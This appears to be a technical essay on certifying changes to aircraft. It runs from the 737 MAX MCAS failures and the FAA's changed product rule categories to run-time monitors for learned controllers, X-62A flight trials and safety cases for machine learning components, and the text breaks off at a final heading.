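The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to certify a fourth generation, the 737 MAX, with larger engines, new winglets and other changes, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. One change was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Engineers wrote the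 rules for MCAS by hand, and it had no learned component.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later modified it to work at low speeds as well. In a covering letter, the review's chair, Christopher Hart, described an evolution from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". MCAS read the angle of attack from a single sensor. False readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Neither crew could recover, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

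The FAA set up the review in June 2019 with members from the agency, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. The members concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule for the flight controls. They also found that the process worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors, because it let the applicant address the change and its affected area in a limited way and did not require an analysis of all interactions across the aircraft.

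The Joint Authorities Technical Review found examples of each weakness:

- Boeing had reused data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier configuration without enough checking, at the level of the whole aircraft, that they still fitted.
- Nobody had evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents that went to the FAA, and the documents were so fragmented that compliance was hard to judge.
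- Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS changed, so the effects on crew workload went unnoticed.
- A decision during certification took the description of MCAS out of the draft crew manual. The FAA board that assesses training needs was therefore not fully aware of the function.
- The hazard assessment assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces by re-trimming the aircraft. The accident crews did not act as the assumption predicted.

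The members' first recommendation was to revise the rule so that applicants evaluate every change "from an integrated whole aircraft system perspective". The system in question includes the flight crew and the maintenance crew. The effort should be proportional to the effect of the change on the aircraft, so a new reading lamp would not need the same analysis as a new flight control function. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety advances in current standards and needs a new certificate. (The FAA had not asked for consensus, so these are recommendations by members and not necessarily the view of all of them.)

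The Boeing case is strong evidence that an untouched part of a system can become dangerous. The sensor and the pilots' habits were much the same as before, but a false reading now moved the tail. The case is weaker evidence that a rule requiring whole-aircraft assessment would have prevented the accidents, because several of the failures were in execution. If an applicant doesn't update its hazard assessment when a function becomes more aggressive, a wider assessment will apply the same outdated assumption to more of the aircraft. The review also found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and changing which parts counted as affected would not have fixed that shortage.

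Proportional effort is difficult because an assessor has to know how far a change reaches before deciding how closely to examine it, and finding that out may be most of the work. MCAS looked minor at first, and an assessor who scaled the effort to its original version would have done too little for the version that went into service.

### The committee's four categories

Congress took up the matter in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to the FAA's *Notice of Availability of Recommendations*, the act required the agency to form an international team on the changed product rule. The FAA then set up the rulemaking committee in April 2024. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the committee's tasks included guidance to ensure that changes are looked at from the perspective of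 the whole aircraft, in nearly the same words as the 2019 recommendation.

The committee responded in its July 2026 addendum by keeping the affected area but making it harder to define too narrowly. The applicant divides the aircraft into components, functions and characteristics and assigns each one to a category.

| Category | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Directly affected | The applicant intentionally changes it | New demonstration of compliance |
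| 2. Indirectly affected | It stays the same, but the conditions around it have clearly changed | New demonstration of compliance |
| 3. Undetermined | Nobody yet knows whether its conditions have changed | Investigate until it fits category 2 or 4 |
| 4. Unaffected | Its conditions have not changed | The original demonstration stands |

The committee's example is a new wing on a transport aircraft. The wing is in category 1. The part of the fuselage that carries it is in category 2, because the loads there are bound to differ. Nobody can be sure whether the loads also change further forward and aft, so those parts of the fuselage start in category 3. Engineers can fly the aircraft with strain gauges along the fuselage and compare the readings with those from the original aircraft. They have to keep measuring further out until the readings match, which marks the edge of the affected area.

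Category 3 must be empty when the certification plan is final. If the applicant doesn't investigate an item, or investigates and gets no clear result, the item goes into category 2. Uncertainty about what a change affects therefore adds to the applicant's work, which gives the applicant a reason to resolve it.

A second recommendation widens the affected area further, because some standards concern the aircraft as a whole. Suppose an applicant replaces one cockpit display. The change physically touches only the display, its bracket and its wiring, but the system safety standard also covers the effects of equipment failure, and a failed display could mislead the crew or disable something else. The committee would therefore extend the area to every system that contributes to the same chain of failure, and to older equipment in the same physical zone that heat or vibration might reach.

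For human factors, the affected area extends to the whole cockpit. An applicant that adds an alert through a small software change would have to consider whether the alert overloads the crew in an emergency. For security, the area extends to systems connected through the data network, so the assessment includes an old flight-critical computer that shares a connection with a new wireless access point. But an applicant that replaces the flight deck displays doesn't have to reassess the landing gear, which has no part in the displays' functions or failures.

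The committee originally wanted to consider practicality while drawing the area. After an international group of regulators objected in August 2025, it agreed that applicants would draw the area from engineering facts alone. If the result is too burdensome, they could ask for an exception from the latest standards, but they could not make the area smaller. This seems right, because an exception leaves a record that someone can question later, while there may be no record of what was left out of an area drawn too small.

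By the same logic, old test data can still be used for a system that the change affects. Suppose an aircraft's electrical system carries 40 amperes at its peak, the manufacturer tested it at 60, and the new detector adds 4. The added load puts the electrical system in the affected area, but the new peak is only 44 amperes, so the test at 60 can serve as the new demonstration without being repeated. The applicant must still list the system as affected and show the FAA why the old margin is large enough.

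These categories would have brought the sensor into the assessment of MCAS, as part of the chain of failure, along with the pilots' workload when several alarms sound together. But to catch the problems with MCAS, the applicant would have had to repeat the assessment after each major change to the system. The committee calls for a "continuous, and iterative" method, and existing guidance already warns that changes during a certification programme may require reassessment. It is unclear whether engineers would have returned to the list in the fifth year of a busy programme.

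The committee describes a "reference type design" for assessing cumulative effects. This is a configuration that has shown compliance as a whole, and the FAA would compare later versions with it to see whether their combined changes amount to a substantial change. The idea came from the international regulators. The committee doesn't generally favour it and offers its definition as a compromise.

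### What the FAA has done since

All of this is only advice under the committee's charter, which expired on 15 July 2026, a week after the date on the addendum. In mid-August the eCFR still showed section 21.101 as last amended in February 2024, and section 21.19 dates from 2000. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated on 15 September, listed no proposal to change either section. Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* had reported a target of the end of 2025, which the agency missed.

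The FAA has paid more attention to the cost of certification. In June 2026 it proposed to modernise the standards for transport aircraft, and it expects the proposal to save time and money on both new and changed products while maintaining or increasing safety (FAA, 2026). In October, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy complained of lengthy approvals and pointed to international competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). A method that puts every doubtful item into the affected area may be hard to reconcile with these concerns, at least in the short run. The committee would reply that drawing the area too small costs more later, when an applicant discovers an indirect effect near the end of a project.

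### The traffic detector under the four categories

The committee wrote its categories for any change to an aircraft, and none is specific to learned components. Applying them to the light aircraft and its detector might produce a first list like this.

| Item | First category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, computer, network and tracker | Directly affected | They are the new equipment |
| Cockpit display | Directly affected | Its software has to draw a second set of symbols |
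| Source of height above the ground | Indirectly affected | A wrong height can now suppress a traffic warning |
| Electrical supply | Indirectly affected | It carries an extra load |
| Radios | Undetermined | The new computer may interfere with them |
| Existing collision-avoidance equipment | Undetermined | The new data connection may disturb it |
| Pilot's lookout and response to the old warnings | Undetermined | The pilot may rely on the new symbols |
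| Landing gear and fuel system | Unaffected | They have no part in detecting traffic |

Reassessing what the change affects would cover the source of height data, which a list of altered parts would omit because the hardware and its accuracy are unchanged. A 200-foot height error might once have been a nuisance, but near the detector's lower limit it could now switch off a warning about a converging aircraft.

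Engineers can settle some of the undetermined items with little effort. They can measure the noise in the radios with the detector on and off, and they can inspect the connection to the collision-avoidance equipment. If data can only flow out of that equipment, and the connection can't slow or overload it, then no output of the network can affect it. Engineers can do both checks without knowing how well the network recognises aircraft.

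Showing that the change hasn't affected the pilot is much harder. Suppose that pilots currently miss 2% of the warnings from the old equipment, and the applicant wants to show that the detector hasn't raised that rate by a full percentage point. At the usual 95% confidence, and with an 80% chance of passing if nothing has changed, this takes about 2,400 simulated warnings with the detector and as many without it. It takes more if the same few pilots fly all of them. An applicant who does this has more or less carried out the human factors demonstration that it hoped to avoid.

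The committee concedes that in many complex systems an applicant can't practically prove that conditions are unchanged without essentially repeating the full demonstration, and that the item then goes into the affected area. For the pilot's response, then, the applicant would do best to skip the investigation and plan the demonstration from the start.

A learned component makes this outcome more common. The strain from a new wing generally fades with distance along the fuselage, so engineers can find where it ends with a few well-placed gauges, but a false track doesn't fade on its way to the display. Engineers could replay recorded flights with and without the detector and compare what each old part receives, but the result would cover only the recorded conditions. They can often work out a conventional tracker's extreme outputs from its code, but for a network they have to sample the outputs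 or add a limiter.

A later change to the rest of the system can also affect the detector. Two years after fitting it, the owner might have the engine cowling, which is in the camera's view, repainted glossy white. Reflections could then produce false tracks or hide real ones. An assessor who traces only wires and functions would miss this, because the paint affects the detector only through light. The definition of category 2 covers the case, since the conditions around the detector have changed, but an assessor would recognize this only by considering what is in the camera's view.

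Even so, the method avoids a good deal of reassessment. The earlier findings still apply to the landing gear, the fuel system and most of the structure, and the electrical supply needs only an argument based on an existing test. Most of the cockpit and the pilot's use of it need a new demonstration. On an airliner, where many systems exchange data over shared networks, the part that needs reassessment could include much of the avionics.

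The detector's use affects how the change is classified, just as it affects the detector's assurance level. A detector that aids the pilot would leave the aircraft's configuration and most of its certification assumptions as they were, so the FAA might well call the change not significant. The answer would be different if the same network steered the aircraft with no pilot on board. The committee lists a move to autonomous operation, and even a reduction in the minimum crew, among the changes that could invalidate the original assumptions.

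Retraining fits the scheme less well. A new version of the network is a functional change made through software, so the camera and wiring stay as they were, but the network goes back into category 1 and the engineers have to review every item that depends on its output. The rule for cumulative changes is also hard to apply, because the effects of three rounds of retraining can't be added together the way three weight increases can be added to get 12%. Each version could seem acceptable compared with the previous one, while the third performs worse in haze than the version the FAA approved. Testing every version against both the approved one and its predecessor would catch this if the tests included enough hazy conditions.

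### Two rules written with learning in mind

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve repeated updates to a medical device in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and it issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each modification, and assesses the benefits and risks, including the modifications' combined effect. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but any other change goes through the ordinary process.

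For the traffic detector, such a plan might allow retraining on new images of gliders, provided the miss rate doesn't rise in any listed type of weather and the false alarm rate stays under a fixed limit. This would spare the regulator a full review every three months. But the plan would reveal worse performance in haze only if haze were on the list. It also works best for changes that don't affect the device's connections to other equipment.

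The European Union's Machinery Regulation instead selects components by type. It covers safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", for instance a system that stops a robot when it recognises a person. Manufacturers must have an independent body certify these rather than do it themselves, however modest the function looks. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a model frozen after training counts as self-evolving. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 the older Machinery Directive, which has no such category, still governs machines on sale.

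Outside assessment would help with one problem in the MCAS case, that the authority knew too little about a new function to judge it independently. It would help less with integration, because when a learned safety function is built into a larger machine, the requirement for independent assessment covers only the learned system. An independent body could approve the person-detector on a warehouse robot while the manufacturer alone judges whether the robot's older brakes and speed controls still work properly with it.

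## The case for containing the learned component

Developers who retrain a network every few weeks would have to repeat either kind of reassessment each time. Containment could spare them most of this work. Engineers add a monitor that detects when the system is approaching a dangerous state and a backup that can return it to a safe one. If they have verified both, the host system should stay safe whatever the learned component does. The host then keeps its readiness level even if the learned component is immature, because the safety argument doesn't rely on that component.

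This arrangement is called run-time assurance, and the F-16 fighter already has a version of it for human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the jet's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It responds the same way whether the pilot has fainted or misread the altimeter.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

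The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) cites their 1998 conference paper, whose title describes the purpose as "safe online control system upgrades". Engineers could try a new controller, whether learned or not, on a working machine and fall back on the old one if the new one didn't work properly.

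*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) names the parts of a Simplex design. The plant is the physical system under control, such as an aircraft. The primary controller performs well, but engineers can't fully verify it. The monitor, the switch and the backup controller are simpler, and engineers do verify those. With a learned primary controller, the parts work together in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

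1. Sensors measure the state of the plant, such as its position, speed and heading.
2. The learned component proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the plant within its limits if the plant followed that command until the next check.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise the switch sends the backup's command instead.
5. Once the plant is well inside its limits again, the switch can return control to the learned component.

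Step 3 is the difficult one. An aircraft can't stop or turn instantly, so a monitor that waits for it to cross a limit acts too late. The monitor has to act while the state is still recoverable, which means that the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits from there. Singletary and colleagues give an exact definition. Let *h*(*x*) be the margin to the nearest limit in state *x*, and let *φ*(*t*, *x*) be the state that the aircraft reaches after flying the backup manoeuvre for *t* seconds from *x*. Let *h*_b be the margin by which a state belongs to a smaller set in which the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. For a manoeuvre that lasts *T* seconds, define

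*H*(*x*) = min { *h*_b(*φ*(*T*, *x*)), min over 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T* of *h*(*φ*(*t*, *x*)) }

The state *x* is recoverable if *H*(*x*) is zero or more, which means that the aircraft stays within its limits throughout the manoeuvre and ends it somewhere safe. An onboard computer can check this by simulating the manoeuvre from the current state. The formula doesn't include the learned component, so retraining that component doesn't change which states are recoverable.

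A variant checks a whole sequence of proposed commands. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) tests this in simulated aircraft encounters. The monitor accepts a sequence only if no aircraft stalls or breaks the model's other limits and all the aircraft stay far enough apart throughout. The sequence must also end with every aircraft nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. Three aircraft initially flying towards the same point stayed safe even though the controller produced unsafe commands.

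In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance in drones with "complex functions". *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) treats a learned component as one of these functions. According to Cofer, who works at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, the aim was a standard good enough for the FAA to let operators keep changing the complex function and its sensors after the first certification without recertifying the vehicle. This is the full containment claim, but Cofer presents it as a goal for the standard, not something the FAA had accepted.

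Theoretical work has divided the task in the same way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex to limit a learned controller's authority, not to make the controller itself verifiable.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Suppose a learned vision system steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, and an error points the aircraft 5 degrees off the centreline. The monitor takes 1 second to detect the error, and the backup then brakes at 2 m/s² without changing the heading. The aircraft rolls 10 metres before braking starts and 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres while braking. Over the full 35 metres, it drifts 35 × sin 5°, or about 3.1 metres, to the side. The monitor and backup can therefore keep the aircraft on the taxiway only if the outer wheel is at least 3.1 metres from the edge when the error begins.

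Other assumptions give quite different margins.

| Assumption | Distance to stop | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 5 degrees off | 35 m | 3.1 m |
| 10 m/s, 10 degrees off | 35 m | 6.1 m |
| 10 m/s, 5 degrees off, turning to 10 degrees during the delay | 35 m | 5.6 m |
| 10 m/s, 5 degrees off, braking at only 1 m/s² on a wet surface | 60 m | 5.2 m |
| 5 m/s, 10 degrees off | 11 m | 2.0 m |

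If the outer wheel has 5 metres to spare when the aircraft is on the centreline, a monitor designed for the first case can let the aircraft drift 1.9 metres from the centreline before it intervenes. In the next three cases, the aircraft would leave the pavement even though the same monitor worked as designed. At 10 degrees and 10 m/s, the aircraft can't recover even from the centreline.

The containment therefore depends on an assumed worst case for the learned component. Engineers might take the 5 degrees from tests of the network, but then the host's safety depends on the network again, and they have to recheck the figure after each retraining. They could instead enforce the limit, for example with a verified limiter that restricts how sharply the network can steer at a given speed. The safety argument then doesn't depend on the network, but the vehicle has to take turns more slowly. Reducing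 speed helps most, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

### The Collins and Boeing trials

Collins built a demonstration of this kind on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Three conventional monitors independently estimated how far the aircraft was from the centreline. One integrated GPS velocity, one found the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection, and one integrated accelerations from the inertial system. A fourth monitor checked whether the current image resembled the training data.

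A selector chose the position monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance (see the last row of the table) and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software met them.

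To test the arrangement, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. This shows that the mechanism can catch the kind of fault its designers planted. But Cofer gives no count of runs, missed faults or unnecessary stops, so an assessor can't tell from the demonstration how often the containment would fail.

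The companies then worked on collision avoidance in the air. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes Boeing's network, which learned by trial and error over about a million simulated encounters. The network plans a detour of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which the existing autopilot flies. In more than 10,000 random simulated conflicts, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider the 2% failure rate too high for the network to work alone and call for an added safety layer. Boeing demonstrated the network on a full-size Cessna 208 in Washington state in 2021.

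*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the layer that Collins added. When an alert arrives, the network and a conventional planner each propose a detour. The assurance software predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under each plan, then selects a plan that keeps the required separation. Test cases included various encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. Checking a plan before the aircraft flies it removes much of the detection delay that made the taxiway example difficult. But the check needs an assumption about what the other pilot will do, and Osipychev and colleagues trained their network on intruders that never react.

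Collins also analysed Boeing's network with Marabou, a tool that can prove properties of neural networks. If both aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned the aircraft away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. The analysis covered only the network's individual outputs, not whole encounters in closed loop. Such a finding would probably keep the network off an aircraft that had no safety layer, but with a safety layer the network can still fly, as long as the software rejects the bad plan and the conventional planner has a better one.

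### The X-62A

The most extensive flight evidence comes from the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than twenty years to try out experimental flight controls. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's "safety trips" check more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved the trips in the late 1990s, and the Air Force left them unchanged in 2022 when it upgraded the aircraft's computers to run machine learning models.

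Learned agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, making 12 flights in just over two weeks. Breaking Defense (2023) describes a new Lockheed Martin computer system that can host software from different developers. Engineers used it to swap one team's agents for another's in minutes. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 such flights, and the agents had fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the teams progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet to each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

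The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of software across those flights. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* credits the safety trips for this pace. A team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues", according to an official on one of the programmes. The article does not mention a new airworthiness approval for each version. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

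A 1990s safety system allowed a proven aircraft to carry what Gray called "completely unproven robots", which strongly supports the containment claim. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the school already had an aircraft built to survive bad controllers and a trained test pilot ready to take over. Gray says that after the safety system trips, the situation still seems to get worse before it slowly improves, so the aircraft also needs spare altitude. Edwards Air Force Base calls the changed software "flight-critical", which is slightly at odds with the idea that safety didn't depend on it.

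A drone has no pilot on board to take over. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the hazard analysis that the test squadron carried out before learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large drone, in July 2023. The method looks for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts.

In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler form of containment on the X-62A. Their system, Guardrails, blends two commands instead of switching between them:

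command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, with *λ* = e^(−*βH*)

Here *H* is the recoverability margin defined earlier, and *β* sets how abruptly the backup takes over. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the recoverable states, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration.

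Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, over five flights. Even if the tests were independent and typical of real use, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The aircraft's behavior during the tests is more informative than the success count. Its acceleration briefly exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting its angle of attack and pitch to prevent this.

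These are small faults in a test at around 20,000 feet, but they show that the formal guarantee holds only for a simplified aircraft, modeled as a point mass in still air, and for the limits that the engineers wrote down. A learned agent might also find combinations of commands that a test pilot would never try.

The latest tests use more realistic equipment. In April 2026 an agent on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, a parallel campaign tested extra constraints to keep agents within limits set by the operator. In July DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 using an add-on kit that left the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot can take back control with a switch.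 This aircraft is closer to an ordinary mature host than the X-62A, but the announcement gives no figures for how often the pilot had to intervene.

### What the monitor can detect

A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the learned component can fail at the same moment. If low sun dazzles the camera on the taxiway, a second program that uses the same image may lose the centreline too. Collins addressed this with GPS and inertial monitors, which don't need the camera. But independent sensors have errors too. If the GPS position can be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor in the first taxiway case has to act at 5.1 metres from the edge instead of 3.1, which is too much for a taxiway with 5 metres to spare.

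In the collision-avoidance trials, the network and the backup planner both depended on ADS-B, the position reports that aircraft broadcast, so neither could have avoided a glider that wasn't broadcasting. The light aircraft's camera detector is meant to find such gliders, and it's hard to see how anyone could contain it in the same way. Engineers could limit how many false symbols it puts on the display, and the pilot could fall back on the old equipment. But to notice that the detector had missed a glider, a monitor would need some other way of finding gliders that don't broadcast, and if a simple, verified device could do that, the aircraft wouldn't need a network for the job.

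Cofer asked in 2020 whether monitors and backups can really be easier to verify than the learned component. They often can be for steering, because checking whether an aircraft is on the pavement is much easier than steering it well. But checking the output of a perception system may be as hard as the perception task itself.

### False alarms and missing backups

A more cautious monitor intervenes more often when nothing is wrong, and the intervention can be dangerous. An aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of one that is landing, so Collins designed its system to avoid unnecessary stops there. If a monitor stopped one aircraft in a thousand by mistake, an airport with a thousand movements a day would have about one such stop every day. Hobbs and colleagues also cite research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to turn off critical warning systems. A pilot who turned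 off the monitor would remove the containment.

Some situations have no safe backup. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. During take-off, the right response to a problem changes from braking to continuing once the aircraft reaches a certain speed, so a monitor using the wrong speed could choose the wrong response. In most of the failures that Osipychev and colleagues recorded, the intruder started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable, even if a backup had taken over at that point. The closing speed in the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes may have been 1,200 miles per hour, at which two aircraft on a collision course would close a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds.

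The usual reply is that the monitor should keep the system out of unrecoverable states. This works if engineers can identify those states in advance, but it shrinks the region where the learned component has control. Guardrails already took effect rather far from the altitude floor. A monitor that had to prevent every unrecoverable encounter in busy airspace might leave the learned component with very little control.

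### The monitor as a new component

The monitor and backup are also new parts of the host, and they can override the learned component. A backup that brakes or turns an aircraft based on false data could do the same kind of harm as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, however good the network is. Engineers who add a monitor therefore have to trace what it affects, as they would for any other change.

But they should only have to do this once, whereas the learned component may change every month. They can also test the monitor without the network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan for formation flights in which a scripted controller takes the network's place in some of the tests. The testers can then choose the bad commands themselves instead of waiting for the network to make a mistake. The plan also keeps a safety pilot on board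 and leaves room for them to recover the aircraft.

Civil regulators have so far given the claim only limited support. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that neither EASA nor the FAA relaxes the assurance required of a learned component merely because it is a small part of a larger system. The FAA applied this policy to a Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, even though the function was at assurance level D, where failures have only minor effects. This leaves open whether a verified monitor outside the network could justify assigning the network a lower level. EASA is exploring run-time monitors as one way of showing compliance.

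The quality of the learned component matters even with an excellent monitor. Suppose the monitor and backup fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. If the network needs them once in 1,000 flight hours, the combined system fails about once in ten million hours. If a retrained version needs them every hour, the system fails about once in 10,000 hours, even though the monitor hasn't changed. An operator who wants to keep replacing the network therefore has to count how often the monitor intervenes and withdraw any new version that exceeds a set limit.

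## The case for a safety case and operating evidence instead of a readiness level

An operator who counts how often a monitor intervenes is gathering evidence for one claim, that the network seldom needs correcting. Readiness levels don't separate claims this way. A space probe reaches TRL 9 by completing its mission, but treated as a statistical sample, one success shows only that the failure rate is below 95%, with 95% confidence. A design with a thousand successful missions has the same TRL. Some safety engineers would therefore stop relying on a single level and ask which claims about a changed system still have valid evidence.

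UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The FDA asks infusion pump makers for one, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Support in aviation is more uneven. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls the approach "the most suitable method" for increasingly autonomous systems, but finds no explicit mention of it in EASA's guidance on machine learning.

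### A car that gains a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car's emergency braking uses radar to react to vehicles ahead and has worked well for years. The manufacturer adds a camera and a learned detector so that the car also brakes for pedestrians. The safety case's main claim is that the car is acceptably safe in town at up to 50 km/h on dry roads. Part of the argument for that claim might look like this.

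| Claim | Existing evidence | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes stop the car from 50 km/h within 12 metres | Track tests | Stands |
| The brakes act within 0.2 seconds of a command | Bench tests | Stands if the new computer sends the same command over an equally fast link |
| The airbags protect the occupants in a frontal crash | Crash tests | Stands |
| The car does not brake hard without cause | Service record with radar | Reopens, because the detector can now trigger the brakes |
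| The driver keeps watching the road | Studies of drivers using the radar system | Reopens, because drivers may leave pedestrians to the car |
| The detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path at 19 metres or more, within 0.3 seconds | None | New |

The FAA committee's four categories classify an aircraft's components, functions and characteristics, whereas a safety case classifies claims. Adding a learned component can reopen one claim about a piece of equipment while another still holds. For example, the claim about the brakes' stopping distance still holds, but the claim that they don't stop the car needlessly reopens, because the evidence for it came from a system in which only the radar could trigger them.

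The 19 metres come from the other claims. At 50 km/h the car covers about 7 metres during the half-second before the brakes act, and another 12 metres while braking at 8 m/s². If the manufacturer later wants to extend the main claim to wet roads, where the car might brake at only 5 m/s², the detector has to report pedestrians at 26 metres, so its claim has to be re-examined even though the detector hasn't changed.

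### Two methods from York

Researchers at the University of York have developed one method for assuring the learned component and another for assuring the autonomous system around it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, providing standard patterns of argument and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. The process has six stages, which developers work through while they build the component. They define what the component has to do in the larger system, derive its safety requirements, and then justify the data, the training, the verification and the deployment.

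*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned pedestrian detector for emergency braking, much like the one in the example. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence for a single component. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS's safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, and it covers only models that developers train offline on labelled examples. That includes the pedestrian detector but would exclude Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which learned by trial and error.

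The second method is SACE, or Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an iterative process of eight stages, in which engineers derive safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. In the example, this analysis would produce the 19-metre requirement, and AMLAS would then help show whether the network meets it.

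A team needs both methods. A team that used only AMLAS could prove that its network finds pedestrians at 19 metres, even though the car now drives on wet roads and needs to find them at 26. A team that used only SACE could work out the right distance but have no good evidence that its network meets it. When developers retrain the network, they have to redo much of the AMLAS argument but can often keep the SACE one. When an operator moves the vehicle to a new city, the team has to revisit the SACE argument first, which may change what the network has to do.

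### Keeping the case current

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Under the standard, the developer maintains the safety case for the life of the product, so engineers should review the affected claims after retraining a network, moving into a new city or having an unexpected crash. They may also need to review claims when the developer has changed nothing, for example if electric scooters become common on the streets but were rare in the training data. In a talk reported by UL Standards & Engagement, Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who helped write the standard, said the main additions in the 2023 edition included new requirements for the safety case after an incident.

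The standard prescribes topics and leaves the thresholds to others. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists risk analysis, testing, data integrity, life-cycle concerns and metrics among the things a safety case must address, but the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety. A developer could keep an exemplary case for a vehicle that a regulator would consider too dangerous. (The braking example has a driver, so its manufacturer would be borrowing the approach rather than complying with the standard.)

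Aviation has less guidance to draw on. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes adding oversight of retraining to existing certification processes, along with monitoring for "drift", where the data a model receives in service move away from its training data. It found that practical guidance for after deployment is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

### How much failure-free operation is enough

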